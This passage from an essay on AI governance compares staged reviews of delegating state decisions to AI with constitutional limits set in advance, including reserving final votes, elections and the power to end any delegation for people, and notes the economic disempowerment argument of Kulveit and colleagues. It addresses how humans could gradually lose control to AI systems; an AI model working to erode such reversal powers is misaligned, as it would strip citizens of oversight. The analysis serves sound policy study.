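A review must have consequences. In the calculation with ten delegations, a rule that people must keep at least 80% of their original influence would allow the first four delegations, which leave 81%, and block the fifth, which would leave 77%. Nobody can measure influence that precisely, so a parliament could instead refuse any new delegation until the auditors' success rate returned to its earlier level. This would sometimes block a good tool because of problems that older ones caused, and departments would have some reason to complain.

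### Limits set in advance

Some people would rather write a limit into the constitution now than trust future reviews. A limit protects people best if they adopt it before anyone's budget or career depends on crossing it. *Position* argues similarly that legislatures should pass its proposed tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. A constitutional rule also limits the combined effect of many steps, because every step must stay within the same limit.

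Fixed limits have weaknesses too. Legislators today may forbid something that later proves safe and useful, or fail to foresee the main danger. If the constitution requires a human to make each decision, a ministry can comply in form only by having a clerk approve AI recommendations without reading them. Courts would have to judge whether the clerk really decides, and they would need much the same evidence that a review of delegations produces.

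Staging with the measures above is probably the better approach for a tool that an institution can easily drop, such as captions on a broadcast. Where a mistake could remove people's means of correcting it, setting a limit in advance seems safer, because a limit that comes too late may never take effect, whereas one that is too strict forgoes some years of benefits. A constitution can combine the two approaches by protecting the means of reversal and leaving most other uses to staged trials. It could reserve for people the final vote on laws, the running of elections and the power to end any delegation, and guarantee that citizens can appeal a serious decision to a human with the authority to change it.

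The limit should be hard but not impossible to change. Sweden's constitution, for example, requires parliament to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Under such a rule, a majority that wanted to give AI a reserved power would have to face voters first, and both sides could draw on evidence from lower-stakes trials. The delay could last several years, which would be frustrating if the case for change were strong.

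Neither method addresses the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Even if a constitution preserves citizens' right to switch off an AI system, it can't make the government depend on their work or taxes. If AI replaces most paid work, keeping the government responsive to citizens would also depend on who owns the AI and how the state taxes it, which a parliament can't settle by testing its own software.
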